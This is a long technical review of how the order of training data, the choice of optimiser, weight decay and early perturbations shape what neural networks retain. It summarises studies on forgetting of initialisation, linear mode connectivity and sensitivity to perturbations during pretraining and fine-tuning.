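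The formula is very accurate for a single pair of small steps. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, compared it with the measured gap in several small image classifiers and found ratios between 0.99 and 1.00 for learning rates up to 0.01. However, predictions based on the formula quickly become less accurate as training steps accumulate.

Sweeney used the bracket to predict which order of two datasets would leave a model with the lower loss on a third. With one step on each dataset, the predictions were right in 98.1% of cases for instruction tuning and 98.9% for preference tuning, two common ways of adapting a language model after its main training. With 20 steps on each, they were right in 73.1% and 72.2%. In 1,020 separate trials on Llama models, accuracy was 81.5% at 20 steps and 65.3% at 50, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of these tests trained only 1–2%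 of each model's weights. Because the formula is much less accurate after 50 steps, we can't use it to determine how a language model's first update compares with one 100,000 steps later.

Kwapong looked at somewhat longer phases, training networks to tell one pair of digits apart and then another pair, with about 400 steps on the second task. When both tasks used the same two outputs, accuracy on the first pair fell by an average of 35 percentage points. When each task had its own outputs, it fell by only 1.3 points. The number of later steps was the same in both cases, so the difference came from whether the later updates trained the same outputs as the earlier ones.

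In setups where the network had learned the first task well, the bracket, averaged over the first 20 steps of the second task, predicted fairly well how much the order would matter for the first task by the end, with rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.83. In a setup where the network had learned the first task only partly, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.29. Kwapong attributes the weaker correlations to the large gradient remaining on the first task, which makes the slope of its loss matter more than the curvature.

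A Lie bracket can also be computed for two individual training examples. A LessWrong post, *the training example Lie bracket*, announces an article that does this for a neural network. Its premise is that an ideal model's predictions would not depend on the order of its training data. The network's loss function had some known faults in how it modelled probabilities, and the outputs affected by these faults tended to depend more on order. The post suggests a causal link, but only as a hypothesis.

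### Running the batches backwards

If a batch gets its weight from being applied last, then applying the oldest batch last should make it dominate. Dherin, Avelin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *How iteration composition influences convergence and stability in deep learning*. Whenever a new batch arrives, their method, backward SGD, returns to the starting weights and replays every batch so far, from newest to oldest. If Tᵢ is one update on batch i, then after three batches ordinary training has applied T₁, then T₂, then T₃, while backward SGD has applied T₃, then T₂, then T₁.

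Their simplest example has the loss ½θ², with random noise εᵢ in the gradient of batch i. After n ordinary steps at learning rate η, the weight is

(1 − η)ⁿθ + ηεₙ + η(1 − η)εₙ₋₁ + … + η(1 − η)ⁿ⁻¹ε₁

With η = 0.1, the noise from the last batch is multiplied by 0.1 and the noise from 50 steps earlier by about 0.0005. Each new batch's noise enters with the full factor of 0.1, so the weight never settles. Backward SGD gives the same sum with the indices reversed. The first batch's noise is always multiplied by 0.1 and each new batch's noise by a smaller factor than the one before, so the weight converges to a point that depends mostly on the first few dozen batches.

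Dherin and colleagues prove that this happens whenever every update shrinks the distance between any two weight settings by at least some fixed proportion. They also prove that the limit points of backward SGD have the same distribution as the positions ordinary SGD keeps moving among. So the early batches make the result stable, but on average no better than the late ones would.

They ran both methods for 2,000 steps on an image classifier, ResNet-18, with batches of eight pictures and a constant learning rate. The backward runs had steadier losses with every random seed. On a smaller network, they reset the starting point to the current weights at step 1,000, and the backward run then converged to a different solution with a different test accuracy. The backward method is far too slow for practical use, since 2,000 steps require about two million updates. The 2,000 batches also make up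 only about a third of one pass over the training pictures, so the experiment provides little evidence about full-length training.

Reversing the order of n small steps changes the final weights by about η² times the sum of the brackets over all pairs of batches. A run of 100 steps has 4,950 pairs, so tiny effects from each pair can add up. Dherin and colleagues note that higher-order terms in η also seem to matter.

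### AdamW weights as an average of past updates

Curvature differs between directions and changes during training, but weight decay shrinks every direction at a known rate. This makes it possible to calculate how much each update directly contributes to the final weights. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, point out that the weights are themselves a moving average. An AdamW step is

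θₜ = (1 − ηₜλ)θₜ₋₁ − ηₜuₜ

where uₜ is the averaged gradient divided by the root of the averaged squared gradient. Writing xₜ for −uₜ/λ turns this into

θₜ = (1 − ηₜλ)θₜ₋₁ + ηₜλxₜ

which is a weighted average of the old weights and xₜ. The same substitution for θₜ₋₁, then for θₜ₋₂ and so on back to the start gives the final weights as a sum over all updates. In that sum, xᵢ has the coefficient

cᵢ = ηᵢλ ∏ⱼ₍ⱼ>ᵢ₎ (1 − ηⱼλ)

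The first part is the size of the update when it was made, and the product is the fraction of it that remains after later weight decay. The starting weights also have a coefficient, which is the product of (1 − ηⱼλ) over the whole run, and all the coefficients add up to 1.

With a constant learning rate η and weight decay λ, an update's coefficient falls by a factor of e every 1/(ηλ) steps. This period is called the AdamW timescale, and it is roughly the number of recent updates that the weights average over. For a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, it is about 33,000 steps. A run of 100,000 steps lasts three timescales, so the starting weights keep a coefficient of e⁻³, or about 5%, and the last update has a coefficient about 20 times that of the first.

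The schedule can change this picture completely. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, extended the calculation to changing learning rates. The table applies it to the same run of 100,000 steps, without a warm-up. (Some columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

| Share of the total coefficient | Constant at 0.0003 | Linear decay from 0.0003 to 0 | Linear decay from 0.0006 to 0 |
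|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 5% | 22% | 5% |
| First third of updates | 9% | 29% | 21% |
| Middle third | 23% | 33% | 45% |
| Last third | 63% | 15% | 28% |
| Position of the largest coefficient | the end | 42% of the way | 59% of the way |

Under linear decay, the last updates have almost no time to shrink, but they are tiny to begin with. In the middle column's run, an update made a fraction s of the way through has a coefficient proportional to (1 − s)·exp(−1.5(1 − s)²), which is largest when 1 − s = 1/√3, or s ≈ 0.42. The first third of the updates has almost twice the total coefficient of the last third.

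To a good approximation, the share of the starting weights that remains in the final weights depends only on the average learning rate, so it is 5% in both the first and third columns. A starting value of 0.02 therefore contributes about 0.001 to the final weight. This does not mean that 5% of the finished model's behaviour comes from the random start.

Bergsma and colleagues found that decaying the learning rate linearly to zero gave a lower loss than the other schedules they tried when they trained language models on at least the compute-optimal amount of data. A model with 610 million weights trained this way on 80 tokens per weight reached a lower loss than one trained on 200 tokens per weight with a learning rate that decayed only to 10% of its peak. They attribute this to the final weights averaging over more updates, which cancels more of the noise. If so, a good schedule avoids giving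 too much weight to the most recent updates.

Longer training doesn't necessarily cause more forgetting. Wang and Aitchison trained image classifiers and a small language model on datasets of different sizes. The best averaging timescale, measured in passes over the data, stayed roughly the same, so the best weight decay fell as the dataset grew. Runs tuned this way average over about the same fraction of their data, whatever their length. If weight decay instead stays at the usual 0.1, a run ten times as long as the example, at the same constant learning rate, would reduce the coefficient on the starting weights to about 10⁻¹³.

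### What the coefficients leave out

The calculation treats the updates as given, but each update depends on the current weights, and therefore on all the updates before it. Bergsma and colleagues state this limitation and keep the averaging view because it helps to predict experimental results. Because of this dependence, a small coefficient doesn't prove that an early update had no effect. In the two-valley example, the early shift may contribute almost nothing directly to the final weights, but it determined the direction of the later updates.

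In the product formula for plain SGD with weight decay, each later step multiplies a small difference by I − η(H + λI), while the coefficients include only 1 − ηλ and omit H. The two factors agree only along flat directions, where H contributes nothing. In the earlier two-weight example, weight decay of 0.05 with a learning rate of 0.1 would halve the surviving difference in about 138 steps.

Along a steep direction, early updates disappear much faster than their coefficients suggest. Suppose an SGD run has the same linear schedule from 0.0003 and the same weight decay, and one direction has a constant curvature of 1. An update affects the final position along that direction most if it comes about 83% of the way through the run, compared with 42% along a flat direction. With a curvature of 10, the peak is at 94%. So even under a schedule that flattens the coefficients, late updates can dominate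 wherever later data keeps correcting the weights. Where the curvature is negative, the coefficient understates the effect of an early update.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, tested how quickly language models lose particular texts. They added benchmark questions to the training data, some of them 144 times, and compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on questions left out of training. They measured training length in "Chinchilla" units of about 20 tokens per weight. For a model with 124 million weights, they added the questions during the second unit. One unit later the model was still more accurate on them, but after about five units of clean data the advantage had gone, even for the questions repeated 144 times.

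They found the same pattern in OLMo-7B, a much larger model. Inserting questions four times partway through its training raised accuracy on those questions by an average of 17 percentage points. Another 25,000 steps of ordinary training removed 87% of that gain.

In these experiments, models forgot examples faster than cumulative weight decay alone would cause, as expected if positive curvature also shrinks old updates. Bordt and colleagues therefore treat the weight-decay product as an upper limit on how long a model can remember an example. They apply this limit to the published settings of large models and conclude that many, including Llama 3 405B, have forgotten the data from the beginning of training.

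This is good evidence about recall of specific texts, but the limit was observed in experiments, not proved. A fainter trace could still appear in a training re-evaluation curve, which plots the finished model's loss on each batch against the step when the model saw it. The small-model experiment also inserted its questions only after the first unit of training, when the model was already fairly capable.

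### How long a network remembers the scale of its starting weights

A direct test of forgetting has to vary something at the start of training and look for its effect later. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the scale of the random starting weights. They trained ResNet-9, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with the usual scale multiplied by 25 factors from 0.1 to 2.5. The main experiment crossed these scales with five optimisers and five batch sizes, with ten seeds per combination, for a total of 6,250 runs. Each run lasted 300 passes over the data, with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and decayed along a cosine curve.

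They measure initialisation memory as the gap in average test accuracy between the best and worst initialisation scales. If the gap is zero, the recipe has erased the effect of scale on accuracy.

Networks trained with plain SGD retained much of the effect of their starting weights. At batch size 128, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest, a gap of about 26.5 points. The networks had fitted more than 99.5% of their training images at every scale, so a network can fit its training data without losing the effect of its starting weights. The gap was about the same after 5,000 passes, although that test used a single seed, five scales and a constant learning rate.

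Adam, AdamW and the newer optimiser Muon had gaps of only 4.3, 4.7 and 4.0 points at the same batch size. Adam had no weight decay in this experiment, so weight decay can't explain its small gap. Adding momentum to SGD cut the gap from 22.8 to 10.9 points at batch size 16 but barely helped at 128.

Das and colleagues deliberately chose a low learning rate, which few people would use to train an image classifier with SGD. They also tried a standard tuned recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay of 0.0005 and randomly altered copies of the training images. At batch size 128, the gap was 0.0 points and the test accuracy was 94.2%. This comparison included only the smallest and largest scales.

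Equal average accuracy doesn't mean the runs ended in the same function. The experiment also varied the scale of the random numbers, not the numbers themselves, so a run whose result no longer depends on the scale may still depend on its particular random draw. And it tested the effect of the starting weights, not the effect of the first batches of data.

### Three clocks for forgetting

Das and colleagues argue that the number of passes over the data is the wrong unit for measuring forgetting. They propose three sums over the K steps of a run, one for each mechanism that can erase the start:

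- SGD with batch size b: the sum of η²/b
- an explicit penalty on the squared size of the weights, of strength λ: the sum of ηλ
- Adam and similar optimisers: the sum of η

A network with two weights shows where these come from. Suppose the model predicts a·b, the target is 1 and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly, including (1, 1) and (2, 0.5). Let r = ab − 1 be the current error. One step of SGD with weight decay changes a to (1 − ηλ)a − ηrb and b to (1 − ηλ)b − ηra. Squaring and subtracting gives

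new (a² − b²) = [(1 − ηλ)² − η²r²] × old (a² − b²)

With no weight decay and extremely small steps, a² − b² keeps its starting value, so the starting weights determine which perfect solution the run reaches. Steps of ordinary size shrink the difference at a rate proportional to η². With η = 0.001, halving it would take about 700,000 steps if the error stayed at 1, and it takes longer because the error falls as the model fits the data. Noise from small batches keeps the error from vanishing, which is why the batch size appears in the first clock. Weight decay shrinks the difference at a rate proportional to η. With the same η, λ = 0.01 would halve it in about 35,000 steps, however well the model fits.

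Adam rescales each gradient, so it moves a and b by similar amounts even when one gradient is much larger. This changes a² − b² in proportion to η at every step, but it doesn't necessarily erase the starting difference, because a − b would keep its starting value if the two steps were always exactly equal. The third clock is therefore a weaker explanation of forgetting than the other two.

The clocks fit the image-classifier results reasonably well. The first table covers SGD without momentum or a weight penalty. The clock values in both tables are calculated as if the learning rate had stayed at its initial value.

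| Learning rate | Batch size | Passes | SGD clock | Gap in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 128 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 0.001 | 128 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 300 | 0.05 | 22.8 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 21.9 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |

At the low learning rate and batch size 128, the clock would take about 400,000 passes to reach 1, so 5,000 passes made no difference, as expected. The second table adds the penalty, with 300 passes throughout.

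| Learning rate | λ | Batch size | Penalty clock | Gap in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 128 | 0.09 | 23.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 128 | 0.9 | 18.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 128 | 0.9 | 17.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 16 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 128 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 128 | 9.4 | 0.3 |

The second and third rows have very different settings but the same clock value and almost the same gap. Most rows come from a single seed, and the SGD clock is also running in all of them. Das and colleagues present the clocks as a way to organise their results, not as a theorem about real networks.

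### Equilibrium under normalisation and weight decay

The best theoretical case for complete forgetting applies to networks that combine weight decay with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. If a normalisation layer follows a set of weights w, doubling all of them leaves the output unchanged, so only their direction matters. The gradient is at right angles to w because moving along w doesn't change the loss. Doubling the weights halves the gradient because the same step turns them by half the angle.

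Let G be the length of the gradient when w has length 1, and write ‖w‖ for the actual length. By Pythagoras, one SGD step with weight decay gives

new ‖w‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²G²/‖w‖²

Weight decay shortens the weights, and gradient steps lengthen them. If G stays roughly constant, the two effects balance when ‖w‖⁴ = ηG²/(2λ), regardless of the starting length. Any initial excess in ‖w‖⁴ shrinks by a fraction of about 4ηλ per step. Once the length has settled, each update turns the weights by about √(2ηλ) radians. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, ignoring momentum, that is 0.01 radians per step. If the turns were in independent random directions, about 10,000 steps would turn the weights by one radian.

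This also suggests why the scale of the starting weights mattered so much under SGD without weight decay. In layers followed by normalisation, an SGD step rotates the weight vector by an angle proportional to 1/‖w‖², so a vector that starts 25 times as long rotates 625 times as slowly at first. Without weight decay to shorten the vector, large starting weights act like a very low learning rate. This is consistent with the training times at batch size 128, where the networks with the smallest starting weights took 11 passes to fit their data and those with the largest took 79.

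In *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, Li, Lyu and Arora (2020) call ηλ, the product of the learning rate and weight decay, the intrinsic learning rate. They model SGD as a continuous random process and conjecture that the network's function reaches equilibrium after a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). General theory for such processes allows a much longer, exponential time, because a run might have to cross high barriers between valleys in the loss. If the conjecture is right, then once training reaches equilibrium, neither the starting weights nor the first batches affect the probability of each function training can produce.

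Equilibrium here is a property of those probabilities, not of any single run. Two runs in equilibrium can still compute different functions, just as two well-shuffled decks have different orders, but the difference no longer depends on how the runs started.

The argument holds only if the loss does not depend on the length of the weights, which is untrue of any layer that has no normalisation after it. The learning rate and weight decay must also stay constant for long enough. The conjecture is that the function settles once the weight lengths do, and the calculation above doesn't establish this.

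The penalty results of Das and colleagues can serve as a later test of the predicted timescale, because their networks have normalisation layers and their penalty clock counts steps in units of 1/(ηλ). The gap was still 17 to 19 points at a clock value of 0.9 and below 1 point at 4.7 with batch size 128, which agrees with the prediction. But the test covers only memory of the starting scale, which the length calculation already predicts will fade, so it doesn't rule out other traces of the start.

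Wang and Aitchison prove a related result for AdamW. It applies to networks whose output doesn't depend at all on the scale of their weights. Two runs that start from the same random draw at different scales compute the same function at every step if they have the same schedule of ηλ and the same ratio of initial learning rate to starting scale, and if Adam's small constant ε is rescaled too. They expect the influence of the starting ratio to fade with time, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

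Even if the conjecture holds, it may not apply fully to a language model. The AdamW run in the earlier example lasts three timescales at a constant learning rate, but only one and a half if the rate decays linearly from the same peak. Learning-rate decay also nearly stops the forgetting before training ends. The sum of ηλ grows by only 1% of its total in the last tenth of a linear schedule, so weight decay erases almost none of what the run still retains from its start.

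## How early perturbations send identical runs apart

A training recipe can erase the scale of a network's starting weights and still take two nearly identical runs to different solutions. To find out when this can happen, researchers use a branching experiment, in which they train a network for t steps, copy it, train both copies to the end with a small difference between them, and compare the results. Repeating this for many values of t shows how late in training a small difference can still change the outcome.

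### Measuring the barrier between two finished models

The distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of how much the outcome changed, because weights can differ along flat directions without affecting the training loss. Most branching experiments therefore measure the loss barrier. Let θ_A and θ_B be the final weights of the two copies. For any α between 0 and 1, the mixture αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B is also a network, on the straight line between them. With L for the loss, the barrier is

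max over α of [L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

In the two-valley example, the runs end at −1 and +1, where the loss is −0.25. Halfway between them, at 0, the loss is 0, so the barrier is 0.25. In the two-weight example, the runs end at (1, 1) and (1.2, 0.8). Every point on the line between them also fits the training point perfectly, so the barrier is 0.

Two models with no barrier between them have linear mode connectivity, and researchers say they lie in the same basin. They may still compute different functions, as the two-weight models do.

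A barrier above zero shows that the loss is not convex along the straight path between the two models, since a convex loss never rises above the line joining its values at the ends. The models can still behave identically. In the earlier a·b model, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same prediction, but halfway between them the model predicts 0 and the loss is ½. A curved path may also avoid the barrier. Earlier studies found curved paths of nearly constant loss between image classifiers trained from different starting weights.

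### When runs become stable to batch noise

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) ran the branching experiment on five standard image classifiers. After the branch, each copy trained on the data with its own random order and image alterations. They measured the barrier in classification error instead of loss, and counted a network as stable if error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the line.

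| Network | Data | Stable from | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST digits | the start | 0% | – | 1.7% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet photographs | pass 28 | 16% | about 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet photographs | pass 18 | 20% | about 55% | 24% |

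When the copies branched at the start of training, every network except LeNet had a barrier so high that the mixtures did no better than guessing. The two ImageNet networks needed a much larger share of training to become stable. When stability was measured on training images, they took even longer, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any branching point tested.

Copies that branch later also have less time to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps after each branch point, restarting the learning rate schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

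Two stable copies of ResNet-20 that branch at step 2,000 end up separated by more than half the distance the network travels during its entire training, yet averaging their weights in any proportion gives a network with full test accuracy. There is also no barrier between the two copies at any point in training after the branch. So batch noise still moves the weights a long way after step 2,000, but it no longer determines which basin they end in.

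The change also affects what a network can learn after pruning (deleting its smallest weights). Frankle and colleagues trained ResNet-20, kept only 16.8% of its weights, reset these to their values from an earlier step and trained the smaller network again. Its accuracy was about 3 points below the full network's when they reset the weights to their starting values, but matched it when they used the values from step 500. Step 500 is also when the pruned network became stable to batch noise.

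### What changes in the network over the same steps

In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) tracked ResNet-20 through its first 4,000 steps. During roughly the first ten steps, the gradients were very large and many weights changed sign. The gradients then shrank to a minimum around step 200 and settled at a steady level by step 500. Accuracy reached 55% after 400 steps and almost 80% after 2,000, compared with 91.5% at the end of training.

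They also damaged the weights of pruned networks at a chosen step and measured how well the networks trained afterwards. At step 500, adding random noise about as large as the initial weights removed the whole benefit of the training so far. At step 2,000, the networks still trained well after noise of that size, and kept some benefit at twice the size. Shuffling the weights within each layer removed the benefit at both steps. The first few hundred updates therefore leave a specific arrangement of weights that matters for later training, not just a better range of sizes. Pretraining on randomly labelled pictures for ten passes gave no benefit. These tests measured accuracy, so they do not show which basin a network reached.

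Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, connected the barrier to a change in how the network generalises from one example to another. They used the tangent kernel. For a network with a single output f, it is

κ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. The kernel gives the amount by which a small update that raises the output for x′ also raises it for x. In a linear model such as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is simply the input, so the kernel is x · x′ and never changes. A network whose kernel stayed fixed throughout would train like a linear model. The usual losses are convex for linear models, so no barrier could form.

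In a real network the kernel does change. Fort and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories. When copies branched two to three passes into training, the barrier between them fell almost to zero. The kernel changed very fast during those passes, then kept changing at a slow, steady rate. They saw the same pattern with a constant learning rate, so learning rate decay doesn't explain it.

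They then tested how much the early kernel change contributes to accuracy. After training a network normally up to some point, they replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, which freezes the kernel, and continued training. Freezing the kernel after three or four passes gave less than a third of the error of freezing it at the start. To match ordinary training, they had to wait 30 to 90 of the 200 passes before freezing it. Most of the improvement in the kernel comes before the network's final basin is determined, but some comes well afterwards.

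Fort and colleagues found that copies agreed on more test images the later they branched, even after the barrier had vanished. Frankle and colleagues, however, found that branching time hardly affected the number of images on which two full networks disagreed. The difference may come from the training recipe or from how each group scaled the disagreement. In both studies, copies in the same basin still gave different answers for some images.

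### One small change under identical noise

If two copies see different batches, each step after the branch adds a new difference between them, so the experiment can't show whether one small difference would be enough to make them diverge. Kwok and colleagues removed the other differences. As in the set-up behind the product formula, they trained both copies on identical batches of identically altered pictures and perturbed one copy once, at step t. The hardware gives exactly repeatable results, so unperturbed copies end with identical weights.

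The experiments used two kinds of perturbation. A batch perturbation moves the weights along the gradient of an extra random batch, as one additional training step would. A Gaussian perturbation moves them in a random direction. The size of both was set relative to the scale of the starting weights. The main experiments trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, with a learning rate that rose over the first 2% of the run and then fell linearly.

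- At the start of training, a perturbation of 0.01% of the initial scale produced a large barrier. Changing a single weight was enough.
- After 0.5% of training, or 125 steps, the same perturbations produced much lower barriers.
- After half of training, only perturbations of about 10% of the initial scale produced any barrier.

The single-weight change is far smaller than the rounding differences on ordinary graphics processors. Two runs with the same random seed could therefore end in different basins just because the hardware added some numbers in a different order.

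In these results, the perturbation needed to change the basin grows throughout training. A network becomes stable to batch noise when that perturbation becomes larger than the noise from the batches. These results don't suggest a point after which the outcome is fixed. Kwok and colleagues confirmed that a single perturbation the size of one step's batch noise gives lower barriers than fresh noise at every later step.

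At the start of training, batch and Gaussian perturbations both produced high barriers, so the direction of the perturbation hardly mattered. Later in training, networks were more stable to Gaussian perturbations than to batch ones. A test that uses only batch noise can therefore overstate how sensitive a partly trained network is to perturbations in general.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, independently ran a very similar experiment. They also gave both copies the same noise and applied a single perturbation of size 10⁻⁷ to one of them, but they measured the barrier at many later steps instead of only at the end. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a substantial barrier appeared only if they applied the perturbation before about step 2,500 and measured the barrier after that step. For ResNet-20, the transition came between steps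 100 and 500, at about the time the tangent kernel stopped changing rapidly.

When a network becomes stable depends on the experiment. Frankle and colleagues found that VGG-16 became stable before ResNet-20, while Zhou and colleagues found that it did so well after. This may be partly because one group measured classification error at the end of training and the other measured test loss during training. Both groups found an early sensitive period, but neither result supports a general rule about how many steps it lasts.

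### Changing the recipe

Kwok and colleagues tried to make the start of training less sensitive to perturbations. Warming up the learning rate over 20% of the run instead of 2% lowered the barriers. Replacing ResNet-20 with a shallower, wider network with a similar number of weights also lowered them, and was the most stable of the settings they tried. Combining the two changes worked better than either alone, but perturbations at the start still produced barriers.

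Networks trained with Adam were less stable than those trained with SGD. This is consistent with the finding by Das, Beneventano and colleagues that Adam erased much more of the effect of the initial scale. Their experiment compared average accuracies, and runs can reach the same accuracy in different basins.

The evidence on batch size and weight decay is unclear. Kwok and colleagues say in their main text that larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it, but in an appendix they say that larger batches raise the barriers and weight decay makes training slightly more stable.

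### Whether the two models really differ

A barrier could arise simply because the two copies have the same hidden units in a different order. To test this, Kwok and colleagues used an algorithm that reorders the units of one network to bring its weights as close as possible to those of the other. Reordering did not lower the barriers. The algorithm doesn't always find the best ordering, but it does reduce barriers somewhat between networks with different starting weights, so a difference in order is an unlikely explanation here.

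They also compared the signals inside the two networks. They recorded the outputs of the last block of layers for a set of test images, measured how similar each network's outputs were for different images, and compared these patterns of similarity between the networks. Earlier and larger perturbations led to bigger differences, and bigger differences went with higher barriers. Networks with no barrier between them still differed somewhat.

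If two networks make different mistakes, averaging their outputs should improve accuracy. Averaging did improve accuracy for ResNet-20, and the gain was larger for pairs whose internal signals differed more. This is good evidence that the perturbation changed what the networks learned and not only how their weights encoded it. The pattern didn't hold when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers, a different kind of image network, on CIFAR-100.

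### How well the word "chaos" fits

Several of these papers describe early training as chaotic. In a chaotic dynamical system, tiny differences grow exponentially while the system as a whole stays within bounds. If the product formula held for the whole run with a roughly constant growth rate, the distance between the copies would keep growing exponentially, and a perturbation ten times as large would leave them ten times as far apart.

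Kwok and colleagues found that in ResNet-20, the distance and the barrier both increased during training, but not exponentially, and the curves for different perturbation sizes nearly coincided. In a fine-tuning experiment, they took a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and continued training it on CIFAR-10 for 20,000 steps, with one copy perturbed at the first step.

| Size of perturbation, relative to initial scale | Final distance between copies | Barrier |
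|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 39.4 | 0.00 |
| 0.001 | 39.5 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 40.4 | 0.00 |

A perturbation 1,000 times as large left the copies only 2.5% further apart. The distance evidently grows to a level that depends on the training run, not the perturbation.

In the two-valley example, too, runs that start at +0.0001 and −0.0001 need about 24 more steps to separate than runs that start at +0.001 and −0.001, but the final gap is 2 in both cases. A similar short burst of exponential growth in the first steps of a real run could produce the same result, and the measurements don't rule one out.

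Sensitivity to small changes fades during neural network training, in some cases within a few hundred steps, whereas in a system that stays chaotic a small change has large effects whenever it occurs. "Chaotic" is a reasonable loose description of the opening steps, as in the "chaotic transient" of Fort and colleagues, but it is misleading if taken to mean that small differences keep multiplying until training ends.

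The table again shows that copies can end far apart with no barrier between them. When Kwok and colleagues trained ResNets from random weights, copies that ended farther apart generally had a higher barrier between them. For fine-tuned BERT-type language models, this relationship was weak or absent.

### Fine-tuning from a pretrained model

Fine-tuning is largely stable for small image networks, as one might expect given that a pretrained network starts far from its random initial weights. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 from late checkpoints, perturbations of up to 1% of the initial scale produced almost no barrier. When they started from a checkpoint only 0.24% of the way through pretraining, the results were closer to those of training from scratch. Stability also depended on the tasks, with transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 being more stable than the reverse.

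Language models did not follow this pattern. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT checkpoints from pretraining steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 on five language tasks. MultiBERT is a set of repeated training runs of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. Earlier perturbations during fine-tuning again led to higher barriers. But the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the highest barriers on two tasks, QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question) and RTE (judging whether one statement follows from another).

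They found a similar effect in OLMo-1B, which has about a billion weights. When they fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems from checkpoints taken after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, the later checkpoints could again be less stable. Among the vision transformers, a model with an extra round of training before fine-tuning had barriers about ten times as high as those of a model of the same size without it.

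Kwok and colleagues suggest that the models may have fitted their pretraining data too closely, which could make them brittle, and relate this to work on overtraining. They note that before fine-tuning, the final MultiBERT checkpoint was less accurate than the earlier ones on the two tasks. This is weak evidence, because both tasks have two possible answers and all the checkpoints scored near 50%, about what guessing would give. After fine-tuning, the final checkpoint was the most accurate on both tasks, with 91% on QNLI against 84% for the earliest, though these results average only two runs per setting. So a model can be more sensitive to small changes during fine-tuning and still end up better at the task.

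### Perturbing language-model pretraining

*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* perturbs a language model during pretraining, rather than after it as in the fine-tuning experiments, and follows pairs of runs from the same checkpoint. At one sensitive checkpoint, a weight perturbation of 10⁻⁵ hardly changed the validation loss after 200 further steps. But the two copies differed in their most likely next token in 35.7% of cases and in 16.2% of their benchmark answers.

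The sensitivity was concentrated in particular windows of training. It appeared across random seeds and model sizes, whether the experimenters looked 200 or 2,000 steps ahead. The paper also introduces a score that predicts when a run will be sensitive, and finds that engineers can control the sensitivity with only a small tradeoff.

This extends an observation from image classifiers to language-model pretraining. A tiny change can have a large effect on behaviour, and the effect depends on when the change is made. But the figures come from a checkpoint chosen for its sensitivity, so they are not typical of a whole run. Two thousand steps is also a small part of most pretraining runs, and later training could bring the copies' predictions back together or push them further apart. Disagreement after two thousand steps doesn't establish that the finished models would lie in different basins.

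### Which explanations remain

In the identical-noise experiments, runs separated even though they saw the same batches, so different batches can't be the only cause. If changing one weight is enough to separate runs, the size of the initial difference can't be the main cause either. The effect also doesn't depend on a particular kind of layer, since Kwok and colleagues obtained similar results when they perturbed only the normalisation layers. Sensitivity dropped over the first 0.5% of training, while the learning rate was still rising, so a falling learning rate can't explain the early drop.

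Negative curvature, which enlarges differences in the product formula, remains a plausible cause. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos cite earlier measurements in which the Hessian had both large positive and large negative eigenvalues at the start of training, and the negative ones quickly became very small. This timing is consistent with the explanation, but the measurements did not follow the directions in which two particular runs separate.

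The rapid change in the tangent kernel may be part of the same process. While the kernel is changing, a small difference in weights can alter which examples affect each other and so send later updates in different directions. This would help explain why wider networks are more stable, since theory predicts that the kernel of a very wide network barely changes. But the kernel can't be the whole explanation, because Zhou and colleagues found that it continues to change after the sensitive period, within a limited range, and that this later change still improves accuracy.

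*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) looks for a cause in the weight matrices. The top singular vectors of a matrix are the directions in which it amplifies its input most. Finished models with no barrier between them tend to share these directions. In one experiment, random perturbations disrupted the directions long before they had settled. Larger perturbations raised the barrier, and the agreement between the models' top singular vectors disappeared at the same time. If two models share their most important directions, averaging their weights would mainly cancel less important ones, which could be why the loss doesn't rise. But the perturbation changed both the barrier and the singular vectors, so the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other.

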